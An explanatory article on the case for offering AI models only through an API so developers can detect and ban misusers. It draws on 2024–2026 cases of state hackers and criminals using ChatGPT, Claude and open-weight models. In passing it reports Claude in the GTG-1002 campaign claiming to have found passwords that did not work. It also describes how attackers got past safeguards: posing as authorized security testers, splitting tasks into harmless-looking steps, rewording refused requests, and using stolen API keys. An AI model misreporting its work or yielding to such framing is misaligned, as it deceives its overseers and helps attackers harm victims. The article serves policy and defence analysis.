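# The misuse-detection argument for serving AI models only through an API

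## Two ways to release a model, and the account bans of February 2024

The misuse-detection argument holds that AI developers should keep at least their most capable models on their own servers and let people use them only through an interface. The developer can then see what people do with a model and ban those who use it to cause harm. A developer that publishes a model for download can do neither. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made this argument to the US government in March 2024. Its example was five hacking groups with ties to four governments, whose accounts it had closed the month before.

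### What the developer keeps and what it gives away

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A computer with the weights and a fairly short program for using them can produce the model's answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also train the model further to change how it behaves.

In API-only deployment, the developer keeps the model's weights private. Such a model is called closed. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send text to the developer's computers and get text back. ChatGPT works in much the same way, through a web page. Every request reaches the developer's computers under some account, so the developer can log, filter or refuse the request, or close the account.

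The alternative is to post the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. OpenAI tells users of gpt-oss, the open-weight model family it released in August 2025, that they can run the models on their own infrastructure and fine-tune them, or train them further. When people run a downloaded model on hardware they control, which is called self-hosting, nobody outside sees the requests. The developer can attach a usage policy, as OpenAI did, but cannot see who breaks it. In the *gpt-oss model card*, the technical description of those models, OpenAI conceded that determined attackers could train a released model to stop refusing requests, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

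| What the developer can do | API-only deployment | Published weights, self-hosted |
|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | Yes, for as long as it keeps the records | No |
| Filter requests and answers | Yes | Only if the user leaves the filter in place |
| Ban a user | Yes, though the user may open another account | No |
| Update the model | Yes, for everyone at once | It can publish a new version, but old copies still work |
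| Withdraw the model | Yes | No |

Some users of open-weight models rent access from a company that runs the model for them instead of hosting it themselves. That company can see their requests and close their accounts, even though the original developer cannot.

### From GPT-2 to the API

Before OpenAI settled on the API, it tried releasing a model in stages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent paragraphs. The company declined to publish the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick the recipient into giving up a password or opening a malicious file). It published a much smaller version instead. In May 2019 it adopted what it called staged release, publishing a family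 of models from small to large and looking for harm after each step. MIT Technology Review reported that the first version was 8% of the size of the full model and the next about a quarter.

OpenAI could see very little between the steps because it had no way to watch what people did with downloaded copies of GPT-2. The factors it listed as weighing before the May release included both evidence of use in the wild and "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses". OpenAI also admitted that some other researchers were able to reproduce the model, so holding it back mostly gained time. In a March 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI recalled that it had not observed significant misuse and that this gave it the confidence to publish the full weights (OpenAI, 2024). That is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI could observe so little of how the model was used.

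The company chose differently for GPT-3, a much more capable model, offering it through an API and keeping the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. First, sales would pay for its research. Second, the models were so large that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have run them. Third, an API made it easier to respond to misuse. Since nobody could predict what people would do with the models, it felt "inherently safer" to start with a few users and broaden access over time than to publish a model and be unable to adjust access later. OpenAI's commercial interest and its safety argument therefore both favored an API from the start, though that doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

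In 2020, OpenAI planned to control the use of GPT-3 mostly in advance. Customers had to request access to a private beta, and every application built on the model had to pass a review before it went live. Reviewers asked who the application's end users would be and how its makers planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI also promised to monitor use and to cut off customers for harassment, spam or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). ChatGPT, which opened to the public in November 2022, lets people sign up without such a review, so OpenAI has to find bad users after they have joined.

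OpenAI never stopped publishing weights altogether. It released the weights of CLIP, which relates images to text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) describes gpt-oss as the first open release since GPT-2, which is true only of language models.

### The five groups

On 14 February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft, its business partner and a major investor, published reports on the same case. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) named five groups whose accounts the company had terminated, and Microsoft described the same five at greater length. In security, a "threat actor" is a person or group that carries out attacks, and "state-affiliated" means that it has ties to a government. The groups' names come from Microsoft, which uses the second word to show the country, so every Typhoon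 is Chinese and every Sleet is North Korean. Other security firms use different names, and Bajak (2024) used some of the better-known ones in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*.

| Group | Government ties and other names | What it asked the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal Typhoon | China; Aquatic Panda | Research on companies and security tools, debugging, scripts, translation, text probably meant for phishing |
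| Salmon Typhoon | China; Maverick Panda, APT4 | Translation of technical papers, public information on intelligence agencies and notable people, help with coding errors, ways to hide processes on a computer |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, probably the Revolutionary Guard; Tortoiseshell | Phishing emails, code for apps and websites, ways for malware to escape detection |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea; Kimsuky | Names of think tanks and experts on defense and North Korea, explanations of known software flaws, basic scripts, phishing text |
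| Forest Blizzard | Russia, Unit 26165 of the military intelligence service GRU; Fancy Bear, APT28 | Satellite communication protocols, radar imaging, basic scripts |

The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and GPT-4 was then among the strongest in the world. Some of the requests were plainly hostile. Crimson Sandstorm asked for one email that would appear to come from an international development agency and another that would lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. It also tried to get help with code for evading detection. Emerald Sleet asked about Follina, a publicly known flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool. Salmon Typhoon asked for code that looked malicious, and the model declined to write it.

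Many of the other requests could have come from anyone. An engineering student might ask the same questions about satellites that Forest Blizzard did, and Microsoft compared some of Salmon Typhoon's questions to ordinary use of a search engine. "We really saw them just using this technology like any other user," Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice president for security, told Reuters in a story that Deccan Herald ran as *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran*. OpenAI reported that its models offered attackers only limited help.

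A filter that checks each request for signs of harm will let most of them through if they look ordinary. In this case, the accounts were banned because of who held them. Burt said Microsoft was introducing a blanket ban on state-backed hacking groups using its AI products, whether or not they had broken any law or terms of service. The ban did not cover its search engine, Bing. Enforcing such a ban requires someone who can tell which accounts belong to the groups. China's embassy in Washington rejected the allegations as "groundless smears".

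### How the companies found them

The investigation began with Microsoft's threat intelligence team, which was then tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state groups. To track a group, the team records the digital identities and infrastructure the group uses in attacks, then matches new activity against that record. The team found language model use in activity from infrastructure it had already attributed to known groups. Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI so that OpenAI could look for misuse on its own platform.

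OpenAI then ran its own investigation and terminated the accounts it identified. It described its methods only in general terms, saying that its investigators use the company's models to pursue leads, study how an adversary interacts with the service, and try to judge the adversary's aims. Neither company disclosed what linked a given piece of infrastructure to a given account. The link may have been a network address or an email address, but this is a guess.

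The security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan recalled in their essay *Online Privacy and Overfishing* that security people found the hackers' use of the tools predictable, but immediately asked how Microsoft had discovered it. Schneier had offered an answer within a week of the reports, reasoning in *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* (2024) that the companies could only have known by spying on chatbot sessions. A commenter who signed as "bcs" objected that the companies might have detected the groups by other means, and only then noticed that they were using language models.

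Microsoft's description of the first step fits the reader's version better, but Schneier has a point about what came afterwards. It is hard to see how anyone could describe a draft email aimed at feminists without having read the session's text or something very close to it.

A commenter on another forum went further and doubted that OpenAI could have found such users by itself. The commenter added that, for all OpenAI could tell, Microsoft might have been all five groups. There is no evidence for this. The doubt about OpenAI working alone is harder to dismiss, since the company credited "collaboration and information sharing with Microsoft", and several of its later cases also began with information from outside. In May 2024 a credible source told OpenAI that a group called SweetSpecter was sending malicious emails to OpenAI employees. OpenAI (2025) linked another set of accounts to known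 Chinese groups through infrastructure related to them.

The February discovery therefore depended as much on Microsoft's knowledge of who the groups were as on OpenAI's ability to see activity on its own service. Without Microsoft's records, many of the accounts would have looked like any others. If OpenAI had published GPT-4's weights, Microsoft could still have watched the groups' servers and might have noticed a model running on them. But a group that ran its own copy would have had no account for OpenAI to examine or close.

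### What the companies did not disclose

Neither company said how many accounts it had closed. Reuters asked Burt and Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, but both declined to answer. A year later, Tong (2025) noted in *OpenAI removes users in China, North Korea suspected of malicious activities* that OpenAI had again given no number for a new round of bans, and no time span either. The number of accounts would help indicate whether a few curious operators were trying out a new tool or the groups had already made it part of their routine.

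It is nearly as unclear how long the accounts were active. The only hint is Microsoft's remark that Salmon Typhoon had interacted with language models "throughout 2023". If its accounts stayed open all that time, the group had about a year of access before the ban became public. That could mean that detection was slow, or that investigators noticed the group early and chose to watch it for a while. The published reports don't settle which.

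The case shows that Microsoft and OpenAI could catch some state hackers, but not whether they caught most of them or only a few. Microsoft called the five profiles "a sample" of the activity it had observed, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse. A search that starts from the infrastructure of known groups will tend to miss unknown groups and known groups using new servers.

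Even a group that OpenAI catches may do much of its work elsewhere. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) that when attackers spread their work over several companies' models, investigators at any one company get "just a glimpse" of it.

The February 2024 reports also end with the account closures, and only some of what the groups did next has been made public. OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts whose methods were consistent with those of Emerald Sleet, again after a tip from an industry partner. If the match is right, the group had either resumed using OpenAI's models or never entirely stopped. Other North Korean groups began using AI seriously. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how one of them, Jasper Sleet, used it to invent job applicants, get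 them hired at foreign firms and keep them employed.

Forest Blizzard appeared again in July 2025, using a different model. Ukraine's computer emergency response team found malware called LAMEHUG in phishing emails to Ukrainian officials. Once on a victim's computer, LAMEHUG uses a language model to write the commands it will run there. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in its public catalog of attack methods, lists the malware under APT28, another name for Forest Blizzard. The Ukrainian team identified the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025). The attackers reached the model through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others, rather than running it themselves, so the company had at least a chance to notice them and cut them off. It is not known whether the 2024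 ban affected the group's choice of model.

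## The case for keeping the strongest models behind an API

On 27 March 2024, six weeks after announcing the account closures, OpenAI cited them in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications. The NTIA had asked for comments on powerful models with widely available weights. OpenAI wrote that it could not have disrupted the five groups if it had published the weights of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, because the hackers "could have hosted the model on their own hardware" and never come into contact with the company.

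Most of the comment is about how to test models before release. OpenAI proposed that anyone who builds a model costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess it for catastrophic risks, whether or not they plan to publish the weights. If they do, the tests should cover what a malicious user could turn the model into with further training. OpenAI also expected the abilities of the best models of the day to "eventually proliferate widely", so by its own reasoning an API mostly delays their spread. It compared limiting the release of a dangerous model to how security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until defenders have had time to fix it.

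### Four premises

The argument works only if four things are true:

1. Everyone who uses the model has to go through the developer.
2. The developer can tell which users are malicious.
3. A ban costs those users something, because the other models they can get are worse or because it takes effort to get back in.
4. Publishing the weights ends all of this for good.

Hardly anyone disputes that a developer can see requests sent to its own computers, or that it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. People disagree mostly about how many malicious users a developer can recognize and how much a ban hurts them.

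### Others who make the argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, sent the NTIA a comment on the same day as OpenAI. MIRI (2024) thought the models of the time were too weak to cause a catastrophe and should stay fairly open, partly because outside researchers needed access to them, but it wanted to set a precedent for later models. Its main worry was that nobody can know everything a model can do before releasing it, since people keep finding new ways to prompt and train models that bring out unexpected abilities. If people discover those abilities after the weights are published, the weights can't be withdrawn.

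MIRI also made two observations that weaken OpenAI's example. Weights sometimes leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA-1 did, so a company may fail to keep them private. And Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model that Mistral released in December 2023, seemed about as capable as GPT-3.5. A group that had lost access to GPT-3.5-Turbo could therefore have downloaded a fair replacement by the time OpenAI wrote its comment, though GPT-4 was harder to replace.

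The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used similar reasoning in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a lasting risk of misuse. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks, their safeguards did little to stop them. AISI therefore values the closed models' lead, which it estimates at several months, because it gives defenders time to prepare. It recommends combining several partial protections, but does not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. It also lists benefits of open models, including the ability to run them privately.

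Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, opposed a ban on open-weight models on 27 July 2026. He was responding to reports that US officials might forbid American companies to use Chinese open-weight models. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Amodei agreed that open-weight models may carry a higher risk, because their use is very hard to monitor and they cannot be withdrawn. But he argued that people planning a cyberattack or a biological attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on businesses would not stop them. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

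Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would show whether a given open model adds risk and whether its developer can reduce it. He acknowledged that this would work only if it were global, so China would have to take part. Presumably a developer could not publish a model that failed, at least until it was fixed. If so, the proposal could keep particular models closed without ruling out open weights as a category.

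OpenAI also supports releasing the weights of some models. Its 2024 comment called both open-weight and API releases "tools for achieving beneficial AI". It published the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, and in July 2026 it signed an open letter from technology companies in support of open weights. This is consistent with the misuse-detection argument if the argument applies only to the strongest models, since gpt-oss was weaker than the models OpenAI kept closed. But the company now has to decide for each model whether being able to ban users matters enough to withhold the weights.

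### What a ban is worth

A simple formula shows how the premises fit together. It is this reference's own illustration, and none of these organizations has proposed it.

Take one person who wants to misuse a model. Let *C* be the uplift from the closed model, meaning the extra harm this person can do with it compared with having no AI at all. Let *O* be the uplift from the best open-weight model, and *d* the chance that the developer catches the person and shuts them out. Someone who gets caught falls back on the open model and does *O* of extra harm. Someone who doesn't get caught does *C*. On average the harm is *d* × *O* + (1 − *d*) × *C*. Without any detection it would be *C*, and the difference is what detection achieves:

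harm averted per misuser = *d* × (*C* − *O*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *d* is 0.5, *C* is 10 and *O* is 6. The average harm is then 8 instead of 10, so detection averts 2. If the developer publishes the model, it becomes the best open-weight model, *O* rises to equal *C*, and the harm averted falls to zero. The same happens if a rival publishes a model that is just as good for attacks. A company therefore averts much less harm by keeping its weights private if others publish theirs.

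The main objections to the argument each attack a different part of the formula. The table changes the example to show how.

| Objection | What it says about the formula | Example | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers miss most misusers | *d* is small | *d* = 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Banned users move to open models that are nearly as good | *O* is close to *C* | *O* = 9 | 0.5 |
| AI adds little to attacks | *C* is small, and so is *O* | *C* = 1, *O* = 0.6 | 0.2 |

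Critics can also object, without disputing any of these terms, that open models help defenders and that this benefit might be larger than the harm averted by API-only access.

The formula assumes that the ban comes before the misuser has done damage, but it often comes afterwards. It omits the benefits of warning victims and of using what the developer learns about attackers to improve its safeguards. It also leaves out the harm of monitoring to everyone else.

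Using the average chance of detection can overstate how much harm detection prevents. Suppose a closed model would let an amateur do 1 more unit of harm than an open one would, and an expert 9 more. The developer has a 90% chance of catching the amateur and a 10% chance of catching the expert. Detection then prevents 0.9 units of harm from each, or 1.8 in total, but multiplying the average chance of 50% by the total of 10 units gives 5. If dangerous users are also good at hiding, a developer can close many accounts and still prevent fairly little harm.

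### What the companies have caught since 2024

By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025). The count covers scams, covert propaganda and attempts by authoritarian governments to control people, as well as hacking groups, and a network may consist of a few accounts or many.

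OpenAI's 2026 reports are largely about propaganda and fraud. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel and its "sovereignty" index, which was flattering to Russia. In October the company announced bans on a Russian and an Iranian operation. The Russian operation had set up a research center for Latin America, and Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center's local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for.

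One case shows how much a developer can learn from a single account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports the user brought for editing described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's investigators searched social media for a hashtag named in one report and found accounts using it. The refusal didn't stop the campaign, and the later ban can't have done much either, but OpenAI was able to expose it. The formula doesn't include the value of that exposure.

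### GTG-1002

In the best-known case of a developer interrupting an attack, Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 that a group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into other organizations' networks. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the attackers built software that ran many copies of Claude at once. A human operator chose a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from scanning a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Claude did some of this work badly,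 at times claiming to have found passwords that did not work.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of request. The group got around the training by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and splitting it into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. Unlike OpenAI in February 2024, Anthropic mentioned no outside tip, and its account suggests that a developer can sometimes find a state group from its behavior alone.

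By then the group had targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and brought in the authorities. It later improved the classifiers (programs that automatically flag suspicious text) it uses to detect cyberattacks, and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

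The warnings may have mattered more than the bans, because closing a Claude account does not remove a back door from a victim's computer. There was evidence that GTG-1002 had already passed its access to some victims' networks on to other teams. If the group had been running its own copy of a model, no developer could have warned anyone. However, Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so it is impossible to judge how quickly the company detected it.

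The bans also failed to stop the method from spreading. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) found it in use among every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to individuals. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of what GTG-1002 built.

### Detection today

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the several layers of detection that Anthropic now uses. Classifiers flag suspicious activity, and a team of investigators follows up on some of it. On its most capable models, the company also blocks forbidden requests as they arrive, such as those to develop ransomware. Many other requests are harder to judge because both attackers and defenders make them. For the riskier ones, Anthropic sends users through a verification program so that security professionals can continue their work.

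Verification partly restores the review that OpenAI once required for GPT-3. It also removes the need for classifiers to judge from a technical question whether the person asking it is honest, which they can't do well.

The September 2026 report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one of the cases involved only its less powerful models. The exception was an attempt to copy a stronger model's abilities by collecting its answers. The extra safeguards on the strongest models may explain this pattern, but the report can only cover misuse that Anthropic found.

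### The users who get away

The basic difficulty with the premise that developers can recognize malicious users is that they know how many they have caught but probably not how many they have missed. Nobody outside the companies knows how many were missed either. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection.

Detection sometimes fails. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. The operation had been using Claude to run a daily stream of radio and online content. Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 of the accounts Anthropic had banned, warned that the highest-risk attackers often look ordinary in the kind and number of techniques they use, as in the example of the amateur and the expert above.

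Attackers also hide behind other people's accounts. A customer's software identifies itself to an API with a key, which works like a password. Thieves look for keys that companies have left exposed. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. His requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. He broke into at least 14 of the 42 organizations he targeted. When a developer cancels a stolen key, the customer loses service for a while and the thief switches to another key.

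*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers who illegally sell access to the top American models to customers in China. When access is resold, the developer may see only the reseller's account, with many buyers' requests running through it. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reported in November 2026 that Google had warned of criminals using stolen access to set up similar services, at the expense of the companies they stole it from.

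Banned users can also come back on their own. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier and had to ban again. The operation was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI does not allow access from China, but its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that had disguised their location.

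All this effort can also count in favor of the argument. People who steal keys or buy them from criminals could download an open-weight model for free, so they may well think the closed models are better. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all without success. But a stolen key also gives its user free computing power and a way to act under someone else's name, so its appeal doesn't prove that *C* is much larger than *O*.

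Misuse detection intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. To find a few malicious users, a developer has to examine everyone's requests, including those about medical questions, legal problems and confidential work. MIRI suggested that AI systems could do the monitoring so that no human need read the conversations. That would help with initial screening, but not much once a system had flagged an account, because an investigator deciding whether to ban it will usually want to see what the user wrote. Someone who can't accept that has a good reason to run an open-weight model instead.

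Defenders of the argument reply that imperfect detection is still better than none. This is plainly right in the formula, since even if developers catch only one misuser in ten, the example gives 0.4 units of harm averted per misuser, compared with zero after publication. A developer that catches very few people today can also improve its detection, as Anthropic tried to do after GTG-1002, which it couldn't do for a model whose weights it had published. But the reply shows only that the benefit is greater than zero, not that 0.4 outweighs the loss of privacy and of everything else that people could have done with the weights. It also depends on the closed model being better for attacks than anything a banned user can download.

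## The objection that banned users move to open models

If an open-weight model can do the same work, a banned hacker can download it, train away its refusals and continue unmonitored. The ban may even backfire, because the hacker is about as capable as before and the investigators can no longer read his requests. In the formula for harm averted, *O* then equals *C*, so the number of people the developer catches no longer matters.

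Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, came close to this position in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026). The title refers to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected defenders. Uren argued that ordinary hacking no longer needs the strongest models. He thought open-weight models already make skilled attackers faster, but he did not think they could run a whole campaign unaided. He called trying to keep dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to work on securing computer systems instead.

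Uren's example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies. The security group OALABS Research obtained the hacker's files from a server he had taken over and was using to launch attacks. He used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His instructions were often vague, and the models worked out the details as they looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected data. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines, but Uren cites no test of this.

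The case is better evidence that safeguards fail to catch misuse than that banned users succeed elsewhere. The hacker told the models that he was doing authorized security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and got what he wanted, so he had no reason to switch to an open model.

### Whether attackers switch

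ReliaQuest (2026), a security company that studies criminal forums, reported in June that criminals' preference had shifted toward open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. Forum members often complained about the safeguards on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, and one called GPT models "unusable for a long time now". Members knew the open models were weaker but found them more predictable. They also liked that they could run the models locally, where no provider could cut them off mid-session.

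Most of these complaints are about refusals, not bans, but they show that a weaker model that complies can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses. A banned user who switches to an open model may therefore lose less than the difference in the models' abilities would suggest.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at another security company, Expel, had a different impression. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026), he said that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models take a lot of technical skill and computing power. People without either can also buy access to jailbroken closed models, whose safeguards someone has bypassed.

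Neither source measured what attackers use. Forum posts show what criminals talk about, and the most frequent posters may not carry out the most attacks. Walton gave one analyst's judgment. Both companies sell protection against hackers, so they benefit when the threat looks serious. Both accounts could be right if open models are gaining users but closed models still have more.

Better evidence will be hard to get, because a hacker who moves to a model on his own hardware no longer appears in any provider's records. Sometimes a trace turns up on a victim's computer, as with Forest Blizzard's LAMEHUG malware, but the trace doesn't show why the attackers chose that model.

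OpenAI's case of the user linked to Chinese law enforcement involved an operation that had several models. ChatGPT refused to help with the user's six-part plan against Sanae Takaichi, which included sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report that covered five of the six parts. OpenAI found matching memes online that its models did not appear to have made. One account had labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so another model probably helped, but OpenAI could not say which.

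The user's other reports mentioned Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, that teams in the user's province had tried on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this either. If it is true, the operation already had alternatives when ChatGPT refused, before any ban. The user still kept returning to ChatGPT to polish reports, so attackers may well switch models for some tasks and stay for others.

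Switching also takes work. The same edition of Uren's newsletter describes police takedowns of services that criminals rely on. Bumblebee, a program for installing other malware, returned about five months after police disrupted it in May 2024. But after police took down Rhadamanthys, which steals information, in November 2025, its customers had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks around a replacement.

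Account bans probably disrupt attackers much as police raids on criminal services do, and a developer can ban a user again whenever they return. But an attacker who sets up an open-weight model has to move only once, because no one can take back a downloaded file the way police can raid a rebuilt criminal service.

### Who can watch an open model

Some monitoring remains possible after a model's weights are published. The best open-weight models need expensive hardware. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran one such model on data-center chips that few people have at home. Many users therefore go through a cloud host, as Forest Blizzard did with LAMEHUG, and the host can monitor and ban them.

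However, a host's ban is weaker than a developer's. If Anthropic bans someone, they lose access to Claude until they find a way back in, but if a host bans them, they can open an account with another company that runs the same model. Some hosts also promise not to keep customers' requests, which would leave an investigator with no past requests to review. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of the gap between open and closed models, mentions that people with private tests may choose such hosts to keep the tests secret.

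A determined user can avoid hosts altogether by running an open model himself, though this has drawbacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the research group's August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. A hacker who works only from his own desk may therefore have to use a weaker model than one who uses a data center. A government can buy the larger machines, and anyone else can rent them. A company that rents out bare machines doesn't normally see what a model on them writes.

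Banned users can also use a model on a stranger's machine, because people who run their own models sometimes leave them open to the whole internet by mistake. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like one of these exposed models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes how attackers sent it the full instructions for an AI agent. The agent was to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human, looking for targets, breaking into web software, stealing passwords and installing programs that mine cryptocurrency.

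The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from outside. Most came from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings. Hijackers get computing power for free, so the cost Walton mentioned doesn't deter them. They also avoid providers' bans. The owner of a hijacked model could in principle see the requests, but someone who left the model open by accident is probably not checking.

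### How far behind open models are

An attacker who does switch is limited to what the open model can do. In July 2026, AISI measured the difference between open and closed models with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short hacking tasks, some within reach of a technically minded beginner and others requiring at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts. The network had weaknesses but no defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-guarded one.

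The best open-weight model in these tests was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On the short tasks it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the network attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave less weight to the network result because it had fewer tests of that kind.

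DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was five months behind on the short tasks. It did worse on the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at hacking. A model can evidently be good at short tasks without being able to sustain a long attack.

Three other groups produced estimates. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's estimate came in October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the result for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

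| Test | Open-weight model | Gap in hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, in Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement may come from how each group measures the gap. AISI compares the release dates of two models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarize Epoch AI's result as a comparison between "today's best open-weight model" and the top closed models of 6 to 7 months ago. If they mean that literally, the gap includes the weeks since GLM-5.3 came out and grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. Z.ai had planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights in late August, and counting from then would make the gap about five months, close to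 the other estimates.

The tests also differ in how long they let a model work. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and tasks that take 10.5 hours when it could use ten million. A limit like this could easily affect some models more than others.

The estimated gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap in general ability by almost a factor of two. It also warned that some hosts run open models badly, which makes the models look weaker than they are and overstates the gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open model 93 days behind in general ability as of 3 December 2026, which is less than any of the estimates for hacking.

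Capability is a better measure than months of what a banned user loses. Lyptus also found that the length of tasks the best models can handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. That equals its estimate of how far open models lag, so the best open models could handle tasks roughly half as long. CAISI's results suggest a similar gap. In one test, models had to build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%, although CAISI had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to see what they could do.

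A ban from GPT-5.5 in the summer of 2026 would have significantly hindered someone attempting work this difficult, but it might have barely affected the hacker in Addis Ababa, who succeeded with older models. Uren's argument is therefore strongest for ordinary break-ins, which are probably also what most banned hackers attempt.

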